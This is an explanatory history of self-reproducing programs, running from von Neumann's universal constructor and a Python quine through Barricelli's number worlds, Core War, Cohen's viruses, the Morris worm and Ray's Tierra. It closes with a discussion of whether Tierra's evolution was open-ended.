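# Self-reproducing programs from von Neumann to Tierra: the history of digital replicators

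## How can a machine or a program make a complete copy of itself?

A digital replicator is a program that makes copies of itself. In the late 1940s, when very few electronic computers existed, the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann worked out on paper how a machine could build a copy of itself. Self-copying programs became familiar in the 1980s, first in a game called Core War and then as computer viruses and worms. Around 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a system in which such programs mutated and evolved. People now cite this history in arguments about AI systems that might copy themselves.

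Copying, spreading and evolving are distinct but easily confused. A program copies itself when running it produces a second working program like the first. It spreads when the copies reach new places, such as other computers, and work there too. Evolution happens to a population of copies over many generations, and a program can copy itself and spread very well without it.

A replicator is anything that leaves copies of itself and whose structure influences how many it leaves, whether or not it does the copying. Self-reproduction is narrower and requires a machine or program to produce a working copy of itself, including the instructions for making further copies. Natural selection also requires that the copies vary, that they pass on their variations, and that the variations affect how many copies each one leaves. A program that makes a million perfect copies has therefore not evolved.

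### Von Neumann's builder, copier and tape

Von Neumann set out his design in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949 and in a manuscript he began in 1952 and never finished. Arthur Burks edited and completed both, and they appeared in 1966, nine years after von Neumann's death, as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*.

Von Neumann started from two observations that each seem obvious but contradict each other. The first is that a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, because an automaton that makes another must contain a complete description of it, plus rules for doing the work. Each generation of machines should therefore be simpler than the last. The second is that living things make others like themselves and descend from far simpler ancestors. Von Neumann concluded that complication is "degenerative below a certain minimum level", and that above this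 level a machine can build others as complex as itself or more so. He could not say where the level lies because he had no good measure of complication. Using the number of parts as a crude measure, he guessed that it was in the millions.

The obstacle to self-copying is an infinite regress. Suppose a machine builds by following a plan stored inside it. A complete copy needs a complete plan, and since the plan is part of the machine, the plan must contain a plan of the plan, and so on. Von Neumann described this as a problem of size. In the grid world he used for his detailed design, a machine fills a rectangle of N cells. Its description needs a number for the state of each cell, six more numbers for the rectangle's size and position, and punctuation between them. That takes at least 2N + 12 cells, more than twice the size of the machine that is supposed to contain it.

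His way out was a tape that describes the machine *without* the tape, and a machine that handles the tape in two ways. The machine has these parts:

- A, the builder. Given a tape describing any machine, A builds that machine from the parts lying around it. This is the universal constructor.
- B, the copier. Given any tape, B duplicates it mark by mark and does nothing that the marks prescribe.
- C, the controller. C switches A and B on in the right order, attaches a tape to the new machine and cuts it loose.
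- D, any further machinery, which does whatever the machine is for besides reproducing.

Write φ(A+B+C+D) for the tape that describes all four. Reproduction then goes as follows.

1. C starts B, which uses up the tape and leaves three copies of it.
2. C passes one copy to A. A obeys it, destroying it in the process, and a new A+B+C+D stands beside the old one.
3. C fastens the second copy to the new machine and releases it. The third stays with the parent.

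There are now two complete machines, each with a tape, and either can repeat the process. In the lecture, B made only two copies, which left the parent without a tape; Burks added the third. There is no regress, because no tape has to describe a tape. The argument is not circular either, because von Neumann specified A, B and C to work for any machine and only afterwards chose A+B+C+D as the machine to describe.

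Von Neumann gave several reasons for B to copy a description instead of inspecting the machine and copying it directly. His reason in 1949 was practical. The parts of a machine connect in all directions, so it is hard to keep track of which ones the copier has already dealt with, whereas a tape is a single line. By the time of the manuscript he had a deeper reason. The copier has to prod a part to find out what state it is in, and prodding a live machine may set it going and change the part being inspected, whereas a tape stays still. He also suspected that a machine able to copy any other by direct inspection would run into logical paradoxes of self-reference, but he did not prove this.

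Cells use their genes in the same two ways. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* (Rocha, 2025) points out that one set of molecules translates DNA into proteins while another copies it without translating it, and that von Neumann devised this scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

The double use of the tape also settles which changes a child inherits. Suppose D is a device that stamps out washers, and one element somewhere changes at random. If the change falls in the part of the tape that describes D, the parent carries on as before, but A builds a child with an altered device D′, which perhaps stamps larger washers. B copies the altered tape too, so the grandchildren also have D′. In symbols, (A+B+C+D) + φ(A+B+C+D′) produces (A+B+C+D′) + φ(A+B+C+D′). If the change falls in the tape's description of A, the child gets a faulty builder and is usually sterile. A bent die in the parent's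 own D, with the tape intact, does not reach the child at all, since A works only from the tape. (Damage to the parent's own A, B or C is another matter, and will usually stop it from reproducing properly.)

Offspring can also do more than their parents, because A builds whatever the tape describes. If a change adds a second device to the description of D, the child is built with that device too, while A, B and C stay the same. *From Idea to Reality* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020) argues that von Neumann wanted automata complex enough to solve hard scientific and engineering problems, and that self-reproduction and evolution were a means of getting them. The lectures partly support this, since von Neumann suggested that the definition of self-reproduction should also require heritable mutation, to exclude growing crystals, which make more of themselves.

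Still, the design meets only two of the three conditions for natural selection. Its machines can vary and pass on their variations, but making larger washers does not change how many children a machine has. In a few remarks on evolution, von Neumann noted that machines reproducing in a shared space would get in each other's way, and that such conflicts might drive selection. He added that the conditions for this could be complicated and "deserve study".

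### The design on a grid

The machine in von Neumann's 1949 lectures floated among loose girders, muscles and welding organs. It was easy to picture but hard to analyse, so von Neumann moved to an endless grid of square cells at the suggestion of the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Each cell is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends only on its present state and those of its four neighbours. Some states pass signals along a row of cells, others combine signals, and certain signals turn a blank cell into a working one or make it blank again. A machine is a pattern of cells that builds by extending an arm into blank space and setting the cells there one at a time.

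Nobody could run von Neumann's self-reproducing machine when he designed it. Taylor and Dorin, citing a 1955 article, put the machine and its tape at about 200,000 cells, and a simulation needs at least twice that to show the machine copying itself once. Umberto Pesavento and R. Nobili built the first working version in 1994, and Pesavento described it in *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (1995). They extended von Neumann's rule with extra states that let signals cross and let a cell store one bit, which made the task easier and the machine substantially smaller. The machine scans its tape several times to find where the new tape should go, measure the tape's length, copy it bit by bit, and finally decode it, five bits at a time, as building instructions.

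The design leaves out much that a real self-reproducing machine would need. Von Neumann put off dealing with fuel and energy, and the machine cannot repair itself. The theory also assumes that the first machine already exists, with its tape, and does not explain how it could have arisen. Pesavento himself thought such machines were poor models of living beings because they are rigidly deterministic and do not tolerate faults. Rocha replies that the fragility belongs to the computer versions and not to the scheme of A, B, C and D, since a code with enough redundancy, like the genetic code, could absorb many errors. That may well be right, but Pesavento's machine has no such code.

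Later work has also shown that self-reproduction and universal machinery don't always go together. Christopher Langton showed in the 1980s that a pattern on a grid can reproduce without being a universal constructor. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) proved that a world can contain a computer able to run any program but no self-replicating patterns beyond trivial ones. Its world is a line of cells along which computing heads move, marking each cell as they leave it. A head that meets another's mark halts. Each head can perform any computation in its own territory, but it can't replicate because no information crosses from one territory to the next.

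### A program that prints itself

The trick with the tape fits into one line of the programming language Python:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

When run, this program prints an exact copy of itself, which makes it what programmers call a quine. The quoted text, stored as s, is the tape. The final command, s%s, uses that text on both sides of Python's % operator, which fills the template on its left with the material on its right. Python follows the instructions in the left-hand copy, where %r means "insert the material here, in quotation marks" and %% means "put a plain percent sign". It inserts the right-hand copy without acting on anything in it. The text never has to contain a quotation of itself, just as von Neumann's tape never has to describe a tape.

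The three kinds of change are possible here too. In Python, the computer ignores comments, which start with a # sign, so adding `#hi` is a harmless change.

| Change | Line that runs | Line that it prints |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless addition to the quoted text | `s='s=%r;print(s%%s)#hi';print(s%s)` | `s='s=%r;print(s%%s)#hi';print(s%s)#hi` |
| Damage to the quoted text's copying command | `s='s=%r;print(s%%x)';print(s%s)` | `s='s=%r;print(s%%x)';print(s%x)` |
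| Addition outside the quoted text only | `s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)#hi` | `s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)` |

The harmless addition appears in both the child's body and its text, and every later generation keeps it. The damaged version prints one child, which stops with an error because nothing called x exists. The addition outside the quotation marks disappears after one generation.

A quine only prints its own text, and somebody has to run that text before anything more happens. A program can also copy itself without the quine's trick, by reading its own code directly from the computer's memory. The organisms of Tierra do this and have no separate tape. Von Neumann's worry that probing an active machine would set it in motion does not apply here, because reading code in memory does not execute it.

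### Barricelli's numbers

While von Neumann's machine existed only in manuscript, much simpler replicators were already running on the computer his group had built at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Nils Aall Barricelli, an Italian-Norwegian scientist interested in the origin of life, ran them at night, when the computer was free of defence work. According to George Dyson's *Barricelli's Universe*, the first run began at 10:38 p.m. on March 3, 1953, with starting numbers drawn from a shuffled pack of cards.

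Barricelli built copying into the rules of his world, a row of squares that were each empty or held a whole number. In the simplest version, a number n reappeared in its own square and also n squares away, to the right if positive and to the left if negative. When two numbers landed on the same square, a further rule could put a new number there, which served as a mutation. This world had variation, inheritance and unequal success, and some numbers crowded out others, but a number could only turn into another number. Barricelli's first report, published in Italian in 1954 and in English in 2026 as *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes*, argued from this that Darwin's principle alone cannot explain how a process like biological evolution begins.

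Barricelli's remedy was to let a number reproduce only by interacting with a different number. Under the new rule, a number on its own just moves. It leaves a second copy only if it lands on a square that held a different number in the previous row, and that other number determines where the second copy goes. For example, if a −3 is four squares to the right of a 4, the next row has one 4 where the −3 was and a second 4 three squares to the left of where the original 4 was. Groups of numbers soon settled into patterns that reproduced as wholes. Barricelli (1962), in *Numerical testing of evolution theories*, called them symbioorganisms and described one, (1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 0), that fell apart when alone but multiplied beside the pattern (1, −1), which it gradually destroyed. He called this pattern a parasite, although nobody had designed it to be one.

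Barricelli argued for cooperation because a single gene with two possible forms gives selection only two variants to choose from, while n such genes together give 2ⁿ combinations. This explains why small replicators gain by joining up, but it does not show that joining up is the only way to get variety, since a long tape like von Neumann's offers just as much. Barricelli would have answered that a theory of origins cannot start with anything so elaborate.

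The longer runs, in 1953, 1954 and 1956, used rows of 512 numbers and went on for more than 5,000 generations. At first, most runs stagnated because one pattern filled the whole row within a few hundred generations, which ended collisions and therefore all mutation. In other runs, parasites used up their hosts and then died out, leaving disorder. Barricelli got past these problems by applying different mutation rules in different stretches of the row and by swapping segments between rows running in parallel every few hundred generations. To test for improvement, he then made a pattern from generation 5,000 compete with a relative from generation 1,800. The later pattern took over the entire row within about two dozen generations.

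That is good evidence only of adaptation to one particular world. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), who rebuilt Barricelli's number worlds, note in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* that he never analysed their dynamics rigorously. Evolution in his best run slowed after generation 1,800, and he reported that the same remedy would probably fail with any other combination of rules.

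## What did the self-copying programs of the 1980s do?

The best-known self-copying programs of the 1980s were made of computer instructions, unlike Barricelli's numbers, which existed only in a world whose rules he had written. Some got into machines that other people were using. The programs copied themselves reliably and a few spread very fast, but they did not evolve.

### Core War

In May 1984 the computer scientist A. K. Dewdney introduced readers of *Scientific American* to Core War, a game in which people write programs and then watch them compete. Two programs start at random places in a circular memory of 8,000 cells, with no record of each other's location. A supervising program alternates between them, running one instruction at a time. A program loses if the cell it has reached on its turn does not hold a working instruction.

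The simplest fighter, Imp, is one instruction long:

```
MOV 0 1
```

*Imps*, on corewar.info, explains that Core War counts addresses from the instruction that is running, so 0 means "this cell" and 1 means "the next cell". Imp therefore copies itself one cell ahead. On its next turn the computer runs that copy, which copies itself in the same way. Imp needs no tape or quoted text because the game's MOV command does nearly all of the copying. It leaves a trail of copies right round the memory, though only the one in front is running. If Imp passes over an opponent, the opponent will probably end up running Imp's instruction too. Two Imps then follow each other round the memory, and the battle is a draw.

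Copying is a good strategy in this game because staying put is dangerous. Another simple program, Dwarf, sits still and writes a zero into every fifth cell. Dwarf occupies only four cells, so it never hits itself, but it will eventually overwrite part of any stationary program of five cells or more. One sweep of the memory takes 1,600 zeros, at three turns each. A larger program can survive by copying itself elsewhere before a zero hits it, or by keeping a spare copy to repair itself from. Gemini, for example, copies itself 100 cells further on and then jumps to the copy.

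Gemini reads its own code directly, so it copies whatever is there at that moment. One of its cells holds a number that changes before Gemini copies it, so Gemini has to correct that number in the copy before jumping. Damage to Gemini's code would also pass to the copy, provided the damaged program could still copy itself, whereas in von Neumann's design damage to a parent's body did not reach the child if the tape was intact.

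In a follow-up column, *A Core War bestiary of viruses, worms and other threats*, Dewdney added an instruction that lets one side run several programs at once. A three-line program called Imp Gun uses it to launch one Imp after another. To limit this, Dewdney made a side's programs share its turns, so each of ten programs runs a tenth as often. A two-line defence can then hold off any number of Imps from one direction by repeatedly writing a zero into the cell where they arrive, because the attacker needs ten turns to move ten Imps one cell each.

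Memory and running time limit copying in Core War, as space and food might limit living things. But programs don't evolve during a battle, because they copy themselves exactly, and a zero written over part of a program stops it instead of producing a variant. Programs improve between battles, when people (or language models, in a 2026 experiment) write new ones.

One of Dewdney's readers, Frederick Stahl, had tried to go further on an IBM 650, a 1950s computer. His creatures crawled through memory, "ate" any cell that was not zero, and copied themselves when they had eaten enough. Copying sometimes introduced random changes. Stahl gave up after one full run, in which a sterile mutant ate the only fertile creature. He concluded that interesting results would need far more memory and much longer runs.

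Core War also had a predecessor at Bell Labs, Darwin. Dewdney credited it to Doug McIlroy. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang quoted in *CORE WARS/COREWARS*, credits McIlroy, Victor Vyssotsky and Robert Morris Sr., and dates the game to the early 1960s. The player with the most surviving programs at the end won, so a program could survive and still lose to others that made more copies. McIlroy wrote one that nobody could kill, but it won only a few games, apparently because it was not aggressive enough.

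### Programs that spread with their users

Dewdney's readers also sent in stories of programs that had spread outside any game. David Clark of MIT described a guessing game called Animal, popular with employees of an unnamed company. Whenever someone played it, the program put a copy of itself into another user's directory, replacing any older version there. The copies eventually clogged the company's disks. Someone then released a version that made two copies per game, so that it would gradually replace the old one. A year later, each new copy played one last game and deleted itself.

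If the story is accurate, it describes a single step of natural selection. Each of two variants passed its copying rate on to its copies, and the faster one replaced the slower. However, a programmer had supplied the new variant, and the process stopped there because no others followed.

Richard Skrenta, a high school student in Pittsburgh, wrote a program that hid in the operating system on Apple disks. It infected all his own disks, his friends' disks and some of his maths teacher's. Skrenta wrote another program to remove it, but that program never worked as well as the original.

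Fred Cohen formally defined such programs while a graduate student at the University of Southern California. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as any program that spreads by altering others so that they contain "a possibly evolved copy of itself". "Evolved" here means only "altered". In Cohen's simplest example, the virus looks for a program file that does not begin with the marker 1234567 and attaches itself to the front. When a user next starts that program, the virus runs first, infects another file, and then lets the original program run as usual. The marker keeps the virus from infecting the same file twice.

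By this definition, Core War programs are not viruses, because they do not insert themselves into other programs to be run. A virus also does not have to do harm. Cohen described one that would ask permission and then compress the files it infected, saving more than half their space. He counted a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine code) as a virus when someone uses it to compile a new version of itself.

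A virus can reach anyone linked to its starting point by a chain of sharing. If Alice runs an infected program, her own programs may become infected, and Bob may catch the virus from her without any contact with its author. Cohen concluded that the only policy that provably stopped viruses was isolation, which most users would find unacceptable.

### Cohen's experiments

Cohen thought of his first virus on November 3, 1983, and wrote it in eight hours. Other people had written viruses at least a year earlier, though he called his the first. *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) describes five attacks that November on a shared Unix computer, all with the administrators' permission. He hid the virus in a new program for displaying the file system, which he announced on the electronic bulletin board. In every attack he gained full control of the system in under an hour. The fastest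 took less than five minutes, and the average was under 30. The virus infected even users who knew about the experiment.

These times show how readily people ran each other's programs, and how quickly that could give a stranger an administrator's powers. They are a poor measure of how fast a virus spreads on its own, because Cohen carried out every infection by hand as a precaution and all five attacks were on one machine. The administrators responded to the attacks by banning further security experiments.

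In July 1984 Cohen got permission to experiment on a Univac 1108 that enforced the Bell-LaPadula model, a military security policy that stops secret information from flowing down to users with lower clearance but lets information, including programs, flow up. Cohen had never used that type of computer, but his virus made its first infection after 18 hours of work. After 26 hours, he showed an audience that it could pass from a lower security level to a higher one without breaking any of the system's rules.

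The following month, Cohen began recording who shared programs with whom on working Unix systems. A few sociable users accounted for most of the sharing. He estimated that on the larger of two systems, a virus starting with an ordinary user would reach an average of 24 others in about ten hours. If it started from one of the accounts used to run the system, it would reach 160 within a minute. Protecting a handful of accounts would therefore have greatly slowed a virus.

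### Why no program can detect every virus

Cohen also proved that a perfect virus detector is impossible. A perfect detector would examine any program and always answer correctly whether it is a virus. The proof assumes that someone has written one, called D, and derives a contradiction:

1. Write a program, CV, that runs D on CV's own code.
2. If D answers "virus", CV does nothing. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects another program.
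3. Suppose D answers "virus". CV then infects nothing, so it is not a virus and D is wrong.
4. Suppose D answers "not a virus". CV then infects a program, so it is a virus and D is wrong again.

D is wrong either way, so no perfect detector exists. CV can obtain its own code the way a quine does, or by reading the file that contains it.

The proof shows that every detector makes a mistake about some program, but not that detectors make many mistakes or fail on the viruses people actually encounter. A detector could still catch every virus if it sometimes raised false alarms. It would label CV a virus, for example, and CV would then do nothing, making the label a false alarm. A detector that flagged every program would also catch every virus, but nobody would want to use it. The proof does not settle the practical question of how many false alarms and missed viruses people will tolerate.

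Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, pointed out that any particular virus can be detected. A computer could stop his example virus completely by refusing to run any file that begins with its marker, 1234567. The virus writer could then change the marker to 123456, the defender could respond to that, and so on.

Cohen also sketched a virus that changes some of its own code, which he called an "evolutionary virus". Each time it copies itself, it inserts random, irrelevant statements between its working instructions, so the copies look different but do the same thing. The copies pass on their insertions, but if every variant spreads equally well, selection favours none of them and the population just becomes more varied.

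Selection would begin if detectors caught some variants more often than others. Cohen expected the viruses that were harder to detect to survive, and he compared the likely contest to biological evolution. His prediction is plausible, but he did not test it. Selection could act only on the virus's appearance, because the virus could not change how it infected programs. Cohen dismissed the idea that a virus might arise by chance, comparing it to monkeys at keyboards.

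### The Morris worm

On the evening of November 2, 1988, a program began copying itself across the Internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. Its author was Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell and the son of the Robert Morris who had helped devise Darwin. The program got into machines by exploiting flaws in common network software, guessing passwords, and using accounts that other machines already trusted. It ran only on Sun-3 and VAX computers under the Berkeley version of Unix.

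In *The Internet Worm Program*, Spafford (1988) called the program that spread across the Internet in 1988 a worm because it ran by itself and did not attach itself to other programs. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, preferred to call it a virus because it took over running processes much as a biological virus takes over cells. Spafford's usage is clearer, since the program altered no existing programs. It also deleted no files except its own, and the harm came from the number of copies.

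Morris had tried to limit the number of copies on each computer. The appeals court that later upheld his conviction described a worm that checked whether a computer already had a copy and stayed off if it did, except every seventh time it detected one. In the worm's actual code, a new copy checked for another only after it was running on the machine and had already tried to infect other machines. If it found one, the two exchanged random numbers to decide which would quit, with even odds. But one new copy in seven, chosen at random, skipped the check and was never eliminated by it. Spafford called these copies "immortal". They were probably meant to defeat administrators who might set up a fake worm that responded to the check and made every real copy quit.

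Exempting one copy in seven from the check left far too many running. If 70 copies arrive at a machine, about 70 ÷ 7 = 10 skip the check and stay for good. Even if the other 60 eliminate one another until only one is left, the machine ends up running eleven copies. Another 70 arrivals add another ten. One computer at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 infection attempts in a single night, and a machine that let in that many copies would have kept about 32 of them under this rule alone.

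Seeley, in *A Tour of the Worm*, recorded the worm's effect on the main computer science machine at the University of Utah. On a normal evening, the machine averaged up to two jobs running or waiting. The worm arrived at 8:49 p.m. Pacific time. By 10:01 the average was 16, and at 10:06 the machine reached its limit of 100 processes and became unusable. An administrator killed all the copies at 10:20, but by 10:41 new copies had pushed the average up to 27.

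Other faults besides the one-in-seven rule also let copies accumulate. A copy that lost the draw spent some time guessing passwords before it quit. New copies had no record of which machines were already infected, so they often attacked the one they had come from. Eichin and Rochlis found that the check could fail and leave extra copies running if several copies arrived within a few seconds of each other or if the machine was slow. An overloaded machine was therefore less able to get rid of copies, which overloaded it further. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, considered the one-in-seven rule the likely main cause, but nobody seems to have measured how much each fault contributed.

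Reinfection also helped end the outbreak, because it made the worm impossible to overlook. Programmers at Berkeley published a first set of countermeasures within about 12 hours, and others found more defences over the next day. Meanwhile, many sites had disconnected from the network, which protected some of them but delayed the instructions for stopping the worm.

The often-repeated figure of 6,000 infected machines is weakly supported. According to Make Tech Easier, a technology website, it comes from an estimate that a tenth of the computers at MIT were infected. Applying that share to all 60,000 computers on the Internet gives 6,000. The US General Accounting Office objected at the time that other sites might not have had the same proportion of vulnerable machines as MIT, and sites did vary. One research centre at SRI, in California, found between a third and a half of its machines infected,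 while the machines attacked at the University of Pennsylvania were all immune. Spafford put the total at less than 5% of the network, or under 3,000 machines, but did not explain how he got this figure. The total was probably a few thousand, but the evidence does not support a more exact number. Estimates of the cost are just as rough, with court documents cited in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* giving a range of $200 to $53,000 per site.

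Cornell suspended Morris. In 1990 a federal court convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The US defence research agency DARPA set up the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to future attacks.

The worm spread much further than Cohen's viruses, but it did not evolve either. Morris wrote both of its versions, one for each kind of computer. The immortal copies outlasted the others and made up a growing share of those running on a busy machine, but they did not pass on their immortality. Each of their offspring became immortal at random, with the same one-in-seven chance as any other copy, so the next generation was no more durable than the last. A random change to the code itself could have been inherited, but it would almost certainly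 have stopped the worm from working, because ordinary machine code is brittle.

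## What evolved in Tierra, and did it keep producing new forms?

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, described Core War programs, viruses and worms as "capable of self-replication, but fortunately, not evolution". His main reason for thinking they could not evolve was that machine code is brittle, since practically none of its possible strings is a working program.

Ray was a rain-forest ecologist at the University of Delaware with no formal training in computer science. In October 1989 he described his plan for evolving self-copying programs to artificial-life researchers in New Mexico, and four of them told him that mutating machine code would produce only junk. In *How I created life in a virtual universe*, Ray (1993) recalled thinking that the same objection applied to genes. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, but living things still evolve.

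Ordinary software may also be less brittle than Ray and his critics assumed. *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012) reports that over 30% of random changes to 22 programs left the program still passing its tests. Tests can miss damage, and these changes were to source code and assembly instructions, not to single bits. Harmless changes are not improvements, but they let a population build up variety, so the result counts against the strongest version of the claim, that ordinary code cannot evolve at all.

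### A computer designed for mutation

Ray's solution was to design Tierra, a computer that existed only as software running on a real one. Its machine language had 32 instructions of five bits each. Since five bits have exactly 32 patterns, a flipped bit always turned one valid instruction into another.

Ray kept the set this small by leaving numbers out of the instructions. In most machine languages, an instruction contains numbers, such as the address of the data it works on. Some versions of Core War have only ten commands, but Ray calculated that counting the numbers gives about 10¹¹ different instructions. A Tierran program had to make any number it needed by flipping and shifting bits in the processor.

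Jumps also worked without addresses. A program marked places in its code with short patterns of two do-nothing instructions, written here as 0 and 1. A jump followed by 0 0 0 1 went to the nearest 1 1 1 0, its complement, in either direction. Ray borrowed this from molecules, which bind according to shape rather than position. If no match was within range, the computer recorded an error and went on to the next instruction.

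Each program had a block of memory that no other program could write to, plus a second block for building its offspring. So Tierran programs, unlike programs in Core War, could not destroy each other by overwriting. They could still read and run each other's code, and most of what evolved depended on this.

The memory held 60,000 instructions, and the programs in it took turns on the processor. A setting determined whether long programs got more time than short ones. When the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began removing programs from the front of a queue. New programs joined at the back and moved forward if they caused errors, so the reaper mostly removed old and faulty ones.

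Tierra usually flipped one random bit in memory for every 10,000 instructions it executed, and one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copied. Instructions also occasionally gave wrong results; for instance, the one that added 1 sometimes added 2 or nothing.

Ray also used a virtual computer for safety. Programs that evolved in real machine code might become viruses or worms, and their changing code would make them hard to eradicate. A Tierran program was only data to the real computer, as harmless as a text file. Ray conceded that the danger might not exist, because real machine code might be too brittle to evolve much.

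### How one flipped bit made a parasite

Ray started each run with one 80-instruction program, the ancestor, which he had written to do nothing except copy itself. The pattern 1 1 1 1 marked its beginning and 1 1 1 0 its end. The ancestor found both marks, subtracted one address from the other to get its length, reserved a block of memory that size, and called its copying routine, which began with the pattern 1 1 0 0. Within about 400,000 executed instructions, some 375 copies filled the memory.

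Ray explained how a single mutation could then produce a parasite:

1. Instruction 42 is the third in the pattern 1 1 0 0. If its last bit flips, the pattern becomes 1 1 1 0, which is the mark for the end of the program.
2. A program born with this mutation takes the false mark for its end and calculates its length as 45.
3. It copies only its first 45 instructions, so its offspring has no copying routine.
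4. When the offspring calls the routine, the search for 1 1 0 0 fails in its own code and continues into the code around it, usually for up to 200 to 400 instructions. If a neighbour has the routine, the offspring's processor runs it there and copies the offspring.

The offspring inherits the false end mark, which is now at its actual end, so its descendants are also 45 instructions long.

These parasites could not reproduce alone. They did not harm their hosts directly, but they competed with them for space and had the advantage under settings that favoured short programs. As hosts became scarce, more parasites could not find a copying routine within range. Their failed calls counted as errors, which brought them closer to being killed by the reaper, and the hosts recovered. The two populations rose and fell in cycles like those of predators and prey.

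Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Barricelli had reported parasites among his numbers in the 1950s, but the rules of his simulated world did the copying, whereas Tierra's parasites ran another program's copying code. Nobody wrote the parasites, but Ray's design made them easy to evolve because it let searches run past the end of a program and let programs use each other's code.

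### Immunity, theft and cheating

Some hosts became immune to parasites. When Ray put the 45-instruction parasite between two hosts of one 79-instruction type, it reproduced a little and then died out, whereas with the ancestor it persisted indefinitely. Hosts of length 79 dominated some runs for long periods while new parasites repeatedly failed to invade. Eventually a 51-instruction parasite overcame the immunity. It had arisen from the 45-instruction parasite in a single step, when seven instructions of unknown origin replaced one. Ray tested 14 other 51-instruction parasites against the immune host, and all failed.

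Other hosts, which Ray called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites. One differed from the ancestor by 19 instructions. When a parasite ran this host's copying routine, the routine jumped to the host's own code instead of returning control to the parasite's code. The host's code then loaded the host's position and length into the parasite's processor, which made copies of the host from then on. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction.

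With the parasites gone, the remaining programs were closely related, and a 61-instruction form that could reproduce only in groups took over. Before measuring itself again, it jumped to a pattern at the end of a program instead of the beginning. If a similar program lay just before it in memory, the jump landed on that neighbour's last instructions, and the processor continued from there into the original program's beginning. This let the programs use shorter patterns, which helped make them 24% smaller than the ancestor. Then 27-instruction "cheaters" appeared between neighbours, intercepted the processor as it passed, and made it copy them.

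Ray called the 61-instruction programs social and wrote of their "trust", but these terms refer only to where a processor went next and whose code it copied. The sequence is still good evidence of natural selection, because Ray could put particular programs together and see which survived. *Digital Darwinism* (1992), in the University of Delaware's magazine Messenger, gives a simpler measure of adaptation. The smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

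Evolution continued even when Ray turned mutation off. Parasites copied code inaccurately and moved pieces of it between programs, which produced new combinations. Ray called this a primitive kind of sex, but he had not worked out the mechanism.

To test how parasites affected diversity, Ray turned mutation off, made the programs copy themselves exactly, and started a community with hosts of 20 different lengths. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest lengths were left. He then restarted the same community with the 45-instruction parasite added. After 35 million instructions, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's. Ecologists have seen similar cases, where a predator keeps one species from crowding out the rest. Ray described only one run of each kind, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

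### What happened in long runs

Ray usually measured diversity by counting the different program lengths that appeared. One run of 526 million instructions produced 366 lengths, and another of 2.56 billion produced 1,180. Most were rare, with only 93 lengths in the shorter run and 367 in the longer one ever reaching five individuals. A new length also doesn't necessarily mean a new way of living, so these counts are weak evidence of whether evolution was still producing anything new.

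In the longest runs, Ray gave programs processor time in proportion to their length, so being short was no advantage in itself. Programs around 80 instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs about 400 to 800 instructions long then replaced them within one or two million executed instructions. Long quiet periods alternated with chaotic ones, in which some programs never produced offspring of their own length.

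Two communities died out soon after their dominant programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. Ray suspected that mutation had overwhelmed them. The usual copying error rate supports this explanation, since an 80-instruction program had at most about an 8% chance of an error per copy, while a 1,000-instruction program averaged between 0.4 and 1 errors. Ray had not lowered the mutation rate as the programs grew. Another community died when he raised it sharply.

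### Was Tierra's evolution open-ended?

Ray claimed that evolution in Tierra was open-ended. Most simulations of evolution have a fixed measure of success, he argued, but Tierra's programs changed what success required by becoming part of each other's environment. Once parasites existed, for instance, resistance to them became useful. By his definition, artificial life had to evolve structures or processes that its designer had not planned. Tierra clearly did that, though this doesn't show whether it would have continued to do so.

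Researchers have not agreed on a single test for open-ended evolution. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) distinguishes several kinds of open-endedness. One is the continuing appearance of "interesting" new entities and interactions, though the paper acknowledges that the word "interesting" makes this category vague and subjective.

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, tried to make the question measurable. They gave each genotype (each distinct inherited make-up) a counter that rises by one for every time step the genotype exists. This count is its "activity". The idea is that useful genotypes last longer than useless ones. Diversity is the number of genotypes present, and "new activity" comes from genotypes that have only just lasted long enough to suggest that they are useful. These measures define three classes:

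| Class | Diversity | New activity | Average activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptation | bounded | zero | zero |
| 2: bounded adaptation | bounded | positive | bounded |
| 3: unbounded adaptation | unbounded | positive | bounded |

A useless genotype can also last a long time by luck. To allow for this, Bedau and his co-authors ran a "neutral shadow" beside the system they were testing. Whenever an individual was born or died in the real system, a randomly chosen individual reproduced or died in the shadow. Activity in the real system above the shadow's level was evidence of adaptation.

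Bedau and colleagues tested Echo, a simulated world in which agents fight, trade and mate, and found only classes 1 and 2. They classified the fossil record, measured by families of organisms, as class 3. They suspected that no existing artificial system would reach class 3, but they did not test Tierra.

The comparison with fossils was uneven. The researchers used no shadow for the fossil record, because they took a family's presence in it as sufficient evidence of adaptation. Recent fossils are also more plentiful than old ones, which exaggerates the growth in diversity.

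There is a further difficulty with the word "unbounded". For a quantity f to count as unbounded, its highest value so far, divided by the time t, must stay above zero in the long run:

lim (t → ∞) sup f(t) / t > 0

Growth in proportion to √t fails this test, even though it never stops. If the test counts whole genotypes, Tierra could not pass it, because its memory would hold fewer than 3,000 programs even if each had only 22 instructions. A finite planet also limits how many genotypes can exist at once. In practice, observers can only use the test to tell whether the curves were still rising when the observations ended.

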